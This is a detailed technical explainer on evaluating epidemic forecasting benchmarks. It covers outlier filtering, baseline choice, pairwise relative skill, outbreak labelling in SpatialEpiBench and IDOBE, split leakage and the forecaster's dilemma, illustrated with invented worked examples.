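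Epidemic data are skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones, so the rule could be flagging real peaks. Here is an invented wave of weekly admissions over 20 weeks:

| Weeks | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 24 | 36 | 60 | 110 |
| 11–20 | 180 | 130 | 75 | 42 | 27 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 11 |

Q1 is 12.5 and Q3 is 51, so the rule flags anything above 51 + 1.5 × 38.5, or about 109. It removes weeks 10, 11 and 12, the peak and the weeks on either side of it. These three weeks contain half of all admissions in the wave.

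One-week-ahead persistence has an RMSE of 28.2 on the whole wave and 18.0 after filtering. Two hypothetical models copy persistence except in the three peak weeks, when the first forecasts admissions perfectly and the second forecasts none. Both also have a filtered RMSE of 18.0. Without the filter, the first has an RMSE of 16.5 and the second has an RMSE of 59.2.

The rule can also miss the errors it is meant to remove. Suppose hospitals reported a backlog in week 18, which increased its count from 14 to 100. This raises the limit to 150, so the filter keeps the false 100 and removes only the true peak of 180.

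Applying the rule to the logarithms of the counts would avoid the worst of this. For the original wave, the limit would be about 404 admissions, so every week would stay in, but the rule would still miss the backlog. Comparing each value with the weeks around it would catch the backlog, because a count of 100 between weeks of 16 and 12 is suspicious, and would keep the peak, which has high values on both sides.

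If a model forecasts 50 cases in a region that has none, removing the zeros leaves this false alarm out of the error, though it would matter to an agency that sent staff there because of the forecast. The filter can also be an optional training setting, and a model trained with it may never learn from the peaks.

A filtered score is still useful if the designers remove values for reasons other than their size. The European hub's organisers marked particular observations as anomalies, and Bosse and colleagues excluded these, about 13% of the total. Marking anomalies takes more work than applying a formula, but it doesn't remove a wave just because it is large.

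### Persistence, seasonal repetition, ARIMA and DLinear

An error of 12 admissions means little unless readers know how hard the task was, so researchers compare models with simple forecasts. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a reporting guideline, asks authors to include such a comparison where possible and to justify their choice.

Persistence, which repeats the last observed value, is the usual simple forecast, and for some data it is the best possible one. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that this is true of a random walk, in which each change is noise unrelated to earlier changes. Epidemics are not random walks, because growth tends to continue for a while. But noisy daily data can hide this growth over short horizons, and a model then improves on persistence only slightly, or not at all.

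A seasonal forecast instead repeats the latest available value from the same point in the cycle. For a value h steps ahead with a cycle of m steps, Lyu and colleagues use

forecast for t + h = value at t + h − m × ⌈h/m⌉

where ⌈h/m⌉ means h/m rounded up. The cycle is 7 days for daily data and 52 weeks for weekly data. A forecast made on day 100 for day 110 therefore repeats day 96. At horizons of 7, 14, 21 and 28 days, the rule gives the same forecast as persistence.

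Lyu and colleagues compared the two rules on four datasets:

| Dataset | Cycle | RMSE, persistence | RMSE, seasonal | Seasonal ÷ persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like illness | 52 weeks | 1.08 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Respiratory deaths | 52 weeks | 0.58 | 1.09 | 1.88 |
| RSV hospitalisations | 52 weeks | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| US COVID-19 cases | 7 days | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.09 |

Flu seasons tend to arrive at similar times each winter, so last year's value is a good forecast for this year. The deaths series covers the pandemic, when waves depended on new variants and vaccination as well as the time of year, so last year's value was often badly wrong.

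Whether a model looks useful can depend on which simple forecast it is compared with. On influenza-like illness, STGCN's best RMSE of 0.824, with a 100-observation history, is 24% lower than persistence's 1.08 but no better than repeating last year's value. The scores come from separate experiments that may not have used the same forecast dates, so the tie with the seasonal forecast is only approximate.

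The two fitted univariate models in the main comparison have limits too. The ARIMA model forecasts a weighted average of the latest value and the region's long-run mean, with less weight on the latest value at longer horizons. If a region's mean is 100 cases, today's value is 300, and the one-day weight on the latest value is 0.9, the forecast is 280 for tomorrow and 110 for four weeks ahead. The model therefore forecasts a decline whenever cases are above average, even while a wave is still growing. A version fitted to changes instead of levels could forecast continued growth, much like the rule in the rolling-evaluation example that adds a fraction of the latest change.

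DLinear can learn a weekly reporting pattern from 12 days of input, but 12 weeks of input doesn't reach back to the previous winter. None of the three baselines in the main comparison uses the value from a year earlier, which is the most obvious simple forecast for flu.

Stapper and Funk's *Mind the Baseline* compared ten kinds of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which baseline was used. Model rankings also changed with the baseline. No baseline met all of the researchers' criteria, and those with well-calibrated intervals were not necessarily accurate. Their software manual, *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl*, lists baselines including the last value, the mean of recent values, averages of similar dates in past years, straight-line trends, and classical time-series models.

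Published results with different baselines are therefore hard to compare. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, a study of seasonal flu in the United States, found that more than half of 21 models beat a seasonal baseline. That baseline used only data from earlier seasons, so we can't tell from this result how many of the models would have beaten persistence.

A benchmark should include at least persistence and a seasonal forecast wherever the history is long enough. Researchers should choose one of them as the main reference for each dataset before seeing the results, because picking the better one afterwards would give the reference the benefit of hindsight.

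### How to divide by a baseline's error

Relative errors can mislead even when the baseline is sensible. If a benchmark divides each forecast's error by the baseline's error on the same case, the few cases where the baseline was almost exactly right dominate the average. Suppose persistence forecasts 30 and the outcome is equally likely to be 31 or 50. Forecasts of 31 and 40 have the same expected absolute error, 9.5. But the expected ratio to persistence's error is 0.48 for a forecast of 31 and 4.75 for a forecast of 40, so a model scores better by staying close to persistence.

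*Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that work with company data, tested a common score on 4,553 business forecasts. The score divides each forecast's weighted interval score (WIS) by the reference forecast's WIS and never goes below zero. The honest forecast would have been the best one to submit in only 18.6% of cases. Narrowing the interval would have improved the result in 71.9% of cases, and moving the forecast towards the reference would have improved it in 28.8%.

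The usual solution is to average the scores over many dates before dividing. Bosse and colleagues note that even this is not strictly proper, but that researchers consider it largely unproblematic. Averaging the ratios across regions can also make the ranking of models depend on the baseline. In the example with Large and Small, model B wins when persistence is the baseline, with an average ratio of 0.30 against model A's 0.63. If the baseline instead missed by 25 in Large and 20 in Small, model A would win, with 1.5 against model B's 2.05.

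A geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root, avoids this reversal. Changing the baseline then multiplies every model's score by the same factor, so it can change which models beat the baseline but not how the models rank. The geometric mean fails if any error is exactly zero, so the ratios must use errors averaged over many dates, not errors from single forecasts.

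### Comparing models with missing forecasts

Hub teams sometimes skip a week or a region, so a simple average of scores favours teams that skipped the difficult weeks. In the invented example below, the scores are WIS values, and model D made no forecasts during the surge.

| | Persistence | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 4 quiet weeks | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Each of 2 surge weeks | 40 | 30 | – |
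| Simple average | 16.0 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Scaled relative skill | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

Model D has by far the best average, although it was worse than both others in every week that it forecast. The last row uses pairwise relative skill, a method common in forecast hubs:

1. For each pair of models, find the forecasts that both made, and divide one model's mean score by the other's. On the six weeks they share, C's ratio to persistence is 12.7/16, or 0.79. On the four weeks they share, D's ratio to C and to persistence is 5/4, or 1.25.
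2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios, including a ratio of 1 with itself. This gives 0.86 for C, 1.16 for D and 1.00 for persistence.
3. Divide each result by the baseline's, so that the baseline scores exactly 1 and lower values are better.

If every model has made every forecast, relative skill equals the model's average score divided by the baseline's. When some forecasts are missing, a model's relative skill also depends partly on which other models are in the comparison. Model C's mean WIS was 21% lower than persistence's, but its advantage in relative skill was only 14% because the calculation also includes model D.

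The method can't show how model D would have done in the surge. It effectively assumes that D would have performed as well relative to the other models as it did in quiet weeks, which benefits a team that stops submitting when its model begins to fail. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, used pairwise comparisons on ensembles of European COVID-19 forecasts, and included an ensemble only if all its models were available together for at least half the study period. This limit reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the missing weeks could still include the main wave.

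A retrospective benchmark can avoid most gaps by running every model on every date. If a model's runs fail on some datasets, as GraphWaveNet's did on three, pairwise relative skill would at least allow a comparison with the other methods on the eight datasets it completed. The benchmark should still report the share of forecasts each model made.

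## How is an outbreak marked out in the data?

A benchmark that scores outbreaks separately needs a rule for deciding which weeks belong to one. Health agencies define outbreaks in words. CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions* defines an outbreak as more cases than usually expected at a given time and place in a specific population, such as the students of one school. *Lesson 6*, from a CDC training course, defines "epidemic" the same way. *Definition of outbreak*, from Ireland's surveillance centre, HPSC, also includes two linked cases of the same illness, or a single case of a dangerous disease such as diphtheria. Those criteria suit an investigator who knows who infected whom, but a program can't apply them to a state's weekly totals.

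The CDC definition depends on how many cases are expected. Hospitals expect many flu admissions in January, so an ordinary winter wave is not an outbreak in this sense, but a much smaller number in July could be. For a new disease, nobody knows how many cases to expect. CDC uses the word "cluster" for a suspicious group of cases when the expected number may be unknown.

### Four rules on one curve

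A program needs a numerical rule. Four are common:

- A week belongs to an outbreak if its count is above a seasonal threshold, such as the average for that week in past years plus a margin. This is closest to CDC's wording, but it needs several years of records.
- A week belongs to an outbreak if cases are rising significantly, whatever their level.
- An outbreak is everything between one trough of the curve and the next.
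- An outbreak runs from a trough to the following peak, and the decline is scored separately.

Here is an invented curve of weekly admissions in one region, with a seasonal threshold for each week:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, weeks 1–10 | 22 | 21 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 80 | 76 |
| Threshold | 25 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 | 46 | 50 | 52 |
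| Admissions, weeks 11–20 | 62 | 48 | 40 | 45 | 52 | 58 | 50 | 38 | 24 | 25 |
| Threshold | 52 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 34 | 30 | 28 | 25 | 25 |

Suppose the rising rule selects a week if admissions are at least 10% higher than in the week before. The next table shows the weeks each rule selects and the mean absolute error, in those weeks, of two one-week-ahead forecasts: persistence, and one that always adds 20% to the last value.

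| Outbreak rule | Weeks selected | Persistence | Always add 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 6–11, 14–18 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| Rising by at least 10% | 4–9, 14–16 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Between troughs | 3–19 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| From trough to peak | 3–9, 13–16 | 7.9 | 4.8 |

The threshold rule misses weeks 4 and 5, when the wave is starting, and includes weeks 10, 11, 17 and 18, when admissions are falling but still high. Adding 20% does very well under the rising rule but worse than persistence under the threshold rule. Part of its advantage under the rising rule comes from selecting weeks by their outcome, since a week counts as rising only if admissions went up.

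The best rule for marking out an outbreak depends on the decision the forecast will inform. Hospital managers who are short of beds care about high admissions, including the weeks just after the peak, while an official deciding when to issue a warning cares about the start of the rise.

### How LRTrend works

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) introduced LRTrend, the method SpatialEpiBench uses to label outbreaks, in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*. One part of LRTrend raises alarms using only the data available on the day, and the other uses the whole record to identify when disease was rising. The researchers checked the alarms against these retrospective labels.

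The retrospective part works as follows:

1. Take several reliable data streams for a region. The paper used COVID-19 hospital admissions, confirmed cases and insurance claims.
2. Fit one smooth curve of the underlying disease level to all of them. The logarithm of the expected count in each stream is the sum of a scaling constant for that stream, a weekday effect, and the logarithm of the disease level that day. A penalty discourages abrupt bends in the curve.
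3. Repeat the fit with several strengths of penalty, which gives a range of curves from flexible to stiff.
4. Label a day as part of an outbreak only if every curve is rising on that day.

Lyu and colleagues applied this to US hospital referral regions, areas whose patients tend to use the same major hospitals, from January 2021 to June 2022. In the 152 regions with enough data, they found 488 rises, or 3.2 per region on average. The rises lasted an average of 51 days, so nearly a third of all days were in an outbreak. In San Jose, California, the rises began in July 2021, December 2021 and April 2022, matching the Delta wave and the first two Omicron waves.

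The alarm part of LRTrend fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts in a recent window, such as the last 21 days. The slope estimates the daily growth rate. LRTrend can use other regression models when many counts are small. It raises an alarm when the slope exceeds a cutoff, which the researchers set to give a false positive rate of 5%.

The length of the window matters a great deal. If the daily noise in the logarithms has standard deviation σ, the variance of the estimated slope over n days is

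12σ² / (n³ − n)

If σ is 0.3 and cases double every two weeks, the growth rate is about 0.05 a day. With a 7-day window, the standard error of the slope is 0.057, which is larger than the growth rate. With a 21-day window it is 0.011, about a fifth of the growth rate. But a longer window includes more days from before the rise, which can delay the alarm.

LRTrend can also reduce noise by combining evidence from several data streams. It converts each stream's p-value (how likely such a steep slope would be without an outbreak) into a standard normal score, adds the scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of streams. Three streams that each have a p-value of 0.10 give a combined p-value of 0.013. The formula assumes that the streams are independent, which is doubtful around a holiday that disrupts all of them. Another way to reduce noise is to average a region's slope with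 those of the three regions whose past growth was most similar. This usually improved detection, whereas averaging across regions linked by distance, commuting or travel tended to make it worse.

Using a three-week window, alarms based on any one of the three reliable streams caught 80–95% of the labelled rises, with an average delay of less than two weeks. Weaker streams, such as the share of positive antigen tests, typically caught fewer than 20%. The best results are somewhat circular, because the same three streams defined the rises. When the researchers defined the rises from admissions alone, alarms based on cases and claims still worked well. The researchers do not describe using data vintages, so the delays probably don't include the time lost to late reports.

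### What SpatialEpiBench does with the labels

In SpatialEpiBench, Lyu and colleagues ran LRTrend on each region's full series with its default settings. They do not name the part of LRTrend they used, but the phrase "full series" suggests the retrospective one. They used the resulting labels only to group scores, not as model input.

The default settings come from work on daily COVID-19 data, but two of the 11 main datasets are weekly. Weekly totals have no weekday effect to correct. If the alarm part counts its window in observations, a window of 21 would span 21 weeks, long enough to contain both the rise and the fall of a flu season. The benchmark's paper does not explain how the settings apply to weekly data.

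Each dataset also has only one signal, so its outbreak labels don't rest on agreement between several data streams. A week in Ohio could be labelled an outbreak in the case data but not in the death data, because deaths rise later. "Performance during outbreaks" can therefore cover different dates in different datasets, even for the same disease and state.

The labels are also questionable where cases are rare. In the Australian case data, about 44% of the values inside outbreak intervals are zero, against about half in the whole dataset. Some of these intervals may be only a few cases after a quiet period. In most of the datasets, very high values are no more common inside outbreak intervals than overall. This is expected because the rule marks growth, which starts from low numbers and ends at the peak. The outbreak scores therefore may not describe forecast performance in the weeks when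 hospitals were fullest.

*SpatialEpiBench TsFile* on Hugging Face, a converted copy of the released data, lists a time series and an adjacency map for each dataset but no outbreak labels, so anyone who wants to check the labels may have to recreate them.

### Origin date or target date?

Every forecast has an origin date and a target date, and either could fall inside an outbreak interval. Lyu and colleagues say they recompute the metrics "within" the intervals, which could refer to either date. The difference is negligible one day ahead but large at four weeks.

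Outbreak intervals in the LRTrend paper average 51 days. If forecasts for an interval of that length are selected by target date, 28 of the 51 at a 28-day horizon were made before the outbreak began. If they are selected by origin date, 28 of the 51 are for days after the rise had ended. Under either rule, the number falls to 7 at a 7-day horizon and 1 at a one-day horizon. SpatialEpiBench's example of an outbreak in Missouri lasted only about a month, so almost all the 28-day forecasts selected by target date would have been made before it started.

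The choice can change what the scores seem to show about a model. In the invented curve, consider four-week-ahead persistence forecasts and the rising weeks 5 to 9:

| Weeks 5–9 are the | Errors (forecast minus actual) | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target weeks | −8, −19, −35, −46, −50 | −31.6 | 31.6 |
| Origin weeks | −50, −36, −7, +22, +40 | −6.2 | 31.0 |

The errors are about the same size on average, but selecting by target date makes persistence look as if it always forecasts too low. Selecting by origin date shows that it forecasts too low early in the wave and too high after the peak. SpatialEpiBench reports average signed errors during outbreaks, so readers need to know which of the two dates it used.

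As with scores by calendar period, the two groupings measure different things. Reporting both would take little extra work, because the stored forecasts already contain both dates.

### IDOBE: one outbreak at a time

*IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) cuts whole historical records into separate outbreaks instead of labelling parts of a continuous series. The benchmark, released in April 2026, contains 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases in 248 places. It is meant to represent a new disease, for which forecasters have little history.

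Three quarters of the outbreaks (8,086) come from Project Tycho, a collection of historical US disease reports. Polio, measles, scarlet fever, smallpox and diphtheria account for 7,678 of these. The modern data include 981 outbreaks in COVID-19 case counts, 473 in COVID-19 hospital admissions, 867 in influenza-like illness, 337 in flu admissions and 55 in RSV admissions. All the data are weekly.

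A program called EpidemicKabu split each series into candidate outbreaks. It smooths the series, finds the points where the smoothed curve stops falling and starts to rise, and uses the curvature at each point to decide whether to cut there. The researchers discarded candidates shorter than 8 weeks, to exclude brief spikes, and longer than 52 weeks, to exclude trends lasting several seasons. They then added four weeks of data at each end of the remaining candidates.

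Adiga and colleagues adopt CDC's definition of an outbreak in a footnote, but their rule for marking outbreaks doesn't compare cases with an expected level. An ordinary flu season counts as an outbreak under this rule because it has a trough on either side.

If the smoothing keeps the trough in week 13, the rule would find one outbreak in the invented curve, from week 3 to week 13. The second wave, from week 13 to week 19, would be too short to count. But the four weeks added to the first outbreak would extend it to week 17, so it would include the second wave's rise and peak as its tail.

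#### Forecasts and results

Models in IDOBE forecast one to four weeks ahead and receive more data as the outbreak proceeds. They need at least eight weeks of data before the first forecast. A full-length outbreak has 48 forecast dates, which suggests that the added weeks count towards the eight. If so, the first forecast comes about four weeks after the trough. In the invented curve, that is the end of week 6, when admissions have already doubled, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can predict the start of an outbreak.

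The comparison covers 11 models. ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS) use only data from the outbreak being forecast. The other nine are neural networks trained on other outbreaks. All of them produce 23 quantiles. The table gives results for seven, including a plain feed-forward network (MLP), two more elaborate versions of it (N-BEATS and N-HiTS), a transformer (TFT) and a recurrent network (LSTM). Lower values are better for both measures.

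| Model | Normalised WIS, 1 week | Normalised WIS, 4 weeks | Normalised squared error, 1 week | Normalised squared error, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.0 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| ETS | 4.1 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| MLP | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| N-BEATS | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| N-HiTS | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| TFT | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| LSTM | 4.5 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The simple MLP barely got worse as the forecast horizon grew, and it was the best model four weeks ahead. The two statistical models got worse quickly, though ETS had the lowest squared error one week ahead and was the best model before the peak. TFT did best after the peak, while the MLP-type networks did consistently well in both phases. Adiga and colleagues conclude that developers should train and select models for each phase. An agency can't follow that advice directly, because it only learns some weeks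 later that the peak has passed.

IDOBE divides each forecast's WIS by the observed value, so a normalised score of 3 means the WIS was three times the number being forecast. Averages that high probably come from weeks with very few cases, when a small miss is a large multiple of the outcome. Dividing by the outcome also rewards low forecasts, which is awkward for a benchmark about outbreaks. If next week's count is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 100, the median is 40, but a forecast of 20 has a lower expected ratio of error to outcome (0.43 against 0.53). IDOBE also has no persistence forecast, so its results don't show whether any model would have beaten repeating the last observed value.

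### The random split

To train the neural networks, Adiga and colleagues shuffled the outbreaks and put 60% in the training set, 20% in the validation set and 20% in the test set. No model is tested on an outbreak it was trained on, which prevents the most obvious data leak, but the split does not account for place or date.

If Ohio's Omicron wave is in the test set, each of its five neighbouring states has a 60% chance of having its own Omicron wave in the training set, so there is a 99% chance that at least one does. Across all 50 states, about 30 Omicron waves would be in the training set. The networks receive no dates, but they could learn the unusual shape of that winter's curve: a very steep rise, a holiday dip in reporting, and a fast decline. No forecaster had that information in December 2021.

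Overlapping segments also cause a smaller data leak. Two consecutive outbreaks in the same place share about eight weeks, because each extends four weeks past the cut between them. If the earlier outbreak is in the test set and the later one is in the training set, the model trains on the final weeks it must forecast and on the weeks that follow.

These leaks can help the nine neural networks but not ARIMA or ETS, which use only the current outbreak. Some of the networks' advantage at longer horizons could therefore come from the split. The researchers did not test a different split, so the size of this effect is unknown. A similar leak reduced the error by about 12% in the stock-market experiment by Meyer and colleagues, though with a different kind of data.

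A random split is easier to defend for the historical diseases if the aim is only to learn what epidemic curves generally look like. For a new disease, a better test would leave every outbreak of that disease out of training. For example, the networks could train on the 8,086 Tycho outbreaks, all of which ended by 2015, and then forecast the 1,454 COVID-19 outbreaks. For recurring diseases, the training set could include only outbreaks that ended before the test outbreak began. IDOBE lists the disease, place, start date and end date of every outbreak, so other researchers could make both splits without dividing the data into outbreaks again.

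### Labels made with hindsight

Retrospective LRTrend labels, IDOBE's cuts and any split at the peak all use data from after the forecast origin. This doesn't leak future data into the forecasts if the labels are only used to group the scores. But an agency can act on the finding that model A is best during outbreaks only if it knows, when it makes a forecast, that an outbreak is under way.

IDOBE's use of hindsight goes further, because it cuts the series before the models receive them. Every series in the benchmark begins about four weeks before a trough and contains a wave lasting at least eight weeks, so a network could learn that a rise always follows. In real use, many small rises fade within two weeks, and a model trained only on full outbreaks might predict a wave each time. Testing on IDOBE would not reveal this problem, because the test set excludes short rises too.

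An evaluator can instead group forecasts by an alarm that the agency could have computed on the day. On the invented curve, an alarm that requires admissions to have grown by at least 10% in each of the last two weeks is on at the end of weeks 5 to 9, 15 and 16. For one-week-ahead forecasts made on those dates, persistence has a mean absolute error of 9.7 and the rule that adds 20% has 9.0. When the rising weeks were chosen with hindsight, the errors were 8.7 and 3.3. Adding 20% loses most of its advantage because the alarm is still on in weeks 9 and 16, just before admissions fall.

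Alarms start late, and some stay on too long. *Mixture Likelihood Ratio Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (2012) describes an alarm based on a statistic that compares the evidence for an outbreak starting on each recent date with the evidence for no outbreak. The statistic can stay high after the outbreak ends, for as long as the starting date remains in its window. A fair test of an alarm needs data vintages.

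Researchers can check how much their results depend on the outbreak-labelling rule by rescoring stored forecasts with different labels, which needs no retraining. SpatialEpiBench reports results for one labelling method with one set of settings. Useful additions would be a seasonal threshold for influenza-like illness, which has years of earlier data, and, for every dataset, an alarm computed on the day. If a model beats persistence under only one of these rules, an agency should check whether that rule matches the decision it has to make.

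## What goes wrong when only outbreaks are scored?

An average over the whole calendar can hide how a model performs when cases rise. Suppose a region has 45 quiet weeks in a year and 7 weeks in which admissions climb. Persistence misses by 2 admissions in each quiet week and by 20 in each climbing week, while a competing model misses by 4 and 10. Persistence has the lower mean absolute error, 4.4 against 4.8, and is closer to the outcome in 45 of the 52 weeks. But the competing model halves the error in the climbing weeks, when a hospital has to find beds. RMSE favours the competing model (5.2 against 7.6), but a single large wave can determine which model has the lower RMSE.

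*Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* similarly notes that repeating the latest value can get a high R² (the share of variation that a forecast explains) and even a fairly good WIS, because sharp changes are rare over short horizons. Such a forecast does little to help health authorities make decisions that depend on rises in cases.

So it makes sense for a benchmark to evaluate outbreaks separately. But the obvious method, scoring only the weeks in which cases turned out to rise, can rank a deliberately bad forecaster above a perfect one.

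### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate the problem with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, with the noise supplying two thirds of the variance. The outcomes average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. Three forecasters compete:

- The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts exactly that.
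- The unconditional forecaster always forecasts the long-run average, 0.
- The extremist takes the perfect forecast and adds 2.5 to it every time.

The table gives their errors on all outcomes and on the highest 5%, those above 1.64.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all | Mean squared error, all | Mean absolute error, top 5% | Mean squared error, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
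| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes the extremist is about four times as far off as the perfect forecaster. On the top 5% the extremist wins.

This happens because very high outcomes are usually due in large part to luck. In this simulation, when the outcome is 2, the predictable part is only 0.67 on average. The perfect forecaster therefore falls short by 1.33, while the extremist, at 3.17, overshoots by 1.17. No forecaster could have known in advance that the noise would be large and positive, but scoring only high outcomes selects the cases in which it was.

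The same thing happens to probability forecasts under a proper scoring rule. Keeping only some outcomes ranks forecasters in the same way as multiplying the score by a weight w(y) that is 1 for those outcomes and 0 for the rest. If a forecaster believes that the outcome has probability density g, the forecast with the best expected score is then

f(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz

If a benchmark scores only weeks with more than 150 cases, the best strategy is to report the forecaster's belief with all probability on 150 or fewer cases removed, however likely a quiet week may be, so the score is no longer proper.

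Lerch and colleagues found the effect in real forecasts too. They compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score that the WIS approximates. For growth in the current quarter, a model whose parameters could change over time scored better than a simple autoregression (0.292 against 0.330). On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the autoregression scored better, narrowly for the current quarter (0.654 against 0.659) and more clearly four quarters ahead (0.870 against 0.970). For the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense. An epidemic benchmark in which outbreak errors shrink as the horizon grows would be suspect for the same reason.

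The dilemma is mild when outcomes are highly predictable. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the top 5% once the noise was small enough. In epidemics, the problem should therefore grow with the horizon. In the middle of a seven-week rise, the data available one day ahead already show that cases are rising, but four weeks ahead, whether a date will fall inside an outbreak is mostly unknown.

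### An ideal forecast is too low in every surge

Suppose a region has 100 cases this week. Next week it will have 200 with probability 0.2, and otherwise 100 again. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 120. These are the mean squared errors of three forecasts:

| Forecast | All weeks | Weeks that rise | Other weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, 120 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 400 |
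| Persistence, 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Always 200 | 8,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Scored only on rises, the best forecast is "always 200", which is wrong four weeks out of five.

The ideal forecast is 80 too low whenever cases rise and 20 too high whenever they don't. The models in SpatialEpiBench show errors with the same signs, strongly underpredicting during outbreaks and slightly overpredicting at other times. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to anticipate outbreaks, citing the Missouri outbreak, for which several models forecast only small increases. The models may well have failed, but these errors don't show it, because the outbreak labels come from the full series and so select weeks partly by outcome. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would make errors with the same signs, and would also forecast a small increase before a large one.

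The sizes of the two errors are more informative than their signs. In the example, they cancel once weighted by how often they occur, since 0.2 × 80 = 0.8 × 20. If outbreaks take up a third of all days, an unbiased model that underpredicts by 30 during outbreaks should overpredict by 15 the rest of the time. A model that overpredicts by only 3 is too low on average, which is a fault if it is meant to forecast the mean. A model trained on absolute error forecasts the median instead, so in the example it would correctly forecast 100 and still be 20 too low on average.

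### Persistence can win in rises and still be worse

Now suppose the region is probably past its peak. It has 100 cases, and next week it will have 150 with probability 0.3 and 60 with probability 0.7. The mean is 87.

| Forecast | All weeks | Weeks that rise | Other weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, 87 | 1,701 | 3,969 | 729 |
| Persistence, 100 | 1,870 | 2,500 | 1,600 |

The ideal forecast has a 5% lower RMSE than persistence over all weeks, but a 26% higher RMSE in weeks when the value rises. If the ideal forecast is below the current value and the value then rises, persistence is always more accurate, because it predicts the current value, which is closer to the outcome.

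Lyu and colleagues expected persistence to do badly while cases rise rapidly. It does, because it never forecasts an increase, but a good model can do worse in the same weeks if the evidence available at the time justified forecasting a fall. A model that scores worse than persistence during outbreaks may therefore be bad at forecasting, or the selection may have left out all the weeks in which its cautious forecasts were accurate.

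Losing to persistence over all weeks is much firmer evidence against a model than losing on outbreak weeks. A forecaster can always repeat the last value, so one that used the available data perfectly would never have a higher expected squared error than persistence. If a model's squared error is higher over a long test period by more than chance can explain, the model is using its inputs worse than a rule that repeats the last value. In SpatialEpiBench, most models lose over all weeks, so the case against them doesn't depend on the outbreak scores.

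### What outbreak scores can still show

Outbreak scores measure the forecast errors users would have faced during outbreaks. If a model was 80 cases too low on average in rising weeks, a hospital that relied on it would have been short of beds, even if no better forecast was possible. This is useful for planning a reserve, but it doesn't show which model is better.

Outbreak scores are also less misleading when reported with the scores for all other weeks. "Always 200" scores 0 in rises but 10,000 in the other weeks. Of two models with similar overall errors, one may do better in rises and worse in quiet weeks, and an agency could reasonably prefer it.

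Underprediction is stronger evidence of a flaw if another forecaster with similar information avoids it. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI weather models with HRES, the leading physics-based model. Most of the AI models had lower errors than HRES over all of 2020, but HRES did better on that year's record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every horizon. During heat records, the AI models forecast temperatures that were too low, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. HRES had a much smaller bias.

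The dilemma could explain part of this result. Researchers often train AI weather models to minimise squared error, so the models' forecasts are averages that smooth out extremes. Scoring only the cases where the observation broke a record penalises the models for this smoothing. Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast rather than the observation exceeded the record, and HRES still performed best. SpatialEpiBench has no equivalent of HRES, because every method it tests underpredicts outbreaks.

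### Grouping by what was known at the origin

The simplest remedy is to group weeks by an alarm that the agency could have computed on the day of the forecast, as in the outbreak-labelling example. The ideal forecast still has the best expected score within these groups because they depend only on what was known at that time.

Return to the region with 100 cases and a 20% chance of 200, and add such an alarm. The alarm is on in 20% of weeks, when the chance of a rise is 60%. In the other 80% of weeks the chance is 10%. A forecaster who uses the alarm forecasts 160 when it is on and 110 when it is off. These are the mean squared errors:

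| Forecaster | Alarm on | Alarm off | All weeks | Weeks that rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the alarm | 2,400 | 900 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Always 120 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Persistence, 100 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Always 200 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

The forecaster who uses the alarm scores best in both groups. Only the last column, which requires hindsight, puts "always 200" first. When the alarm is on, underprediction also indicates a real bias. Persistence is 60 too low on average, while the alarm user's errors average zero.

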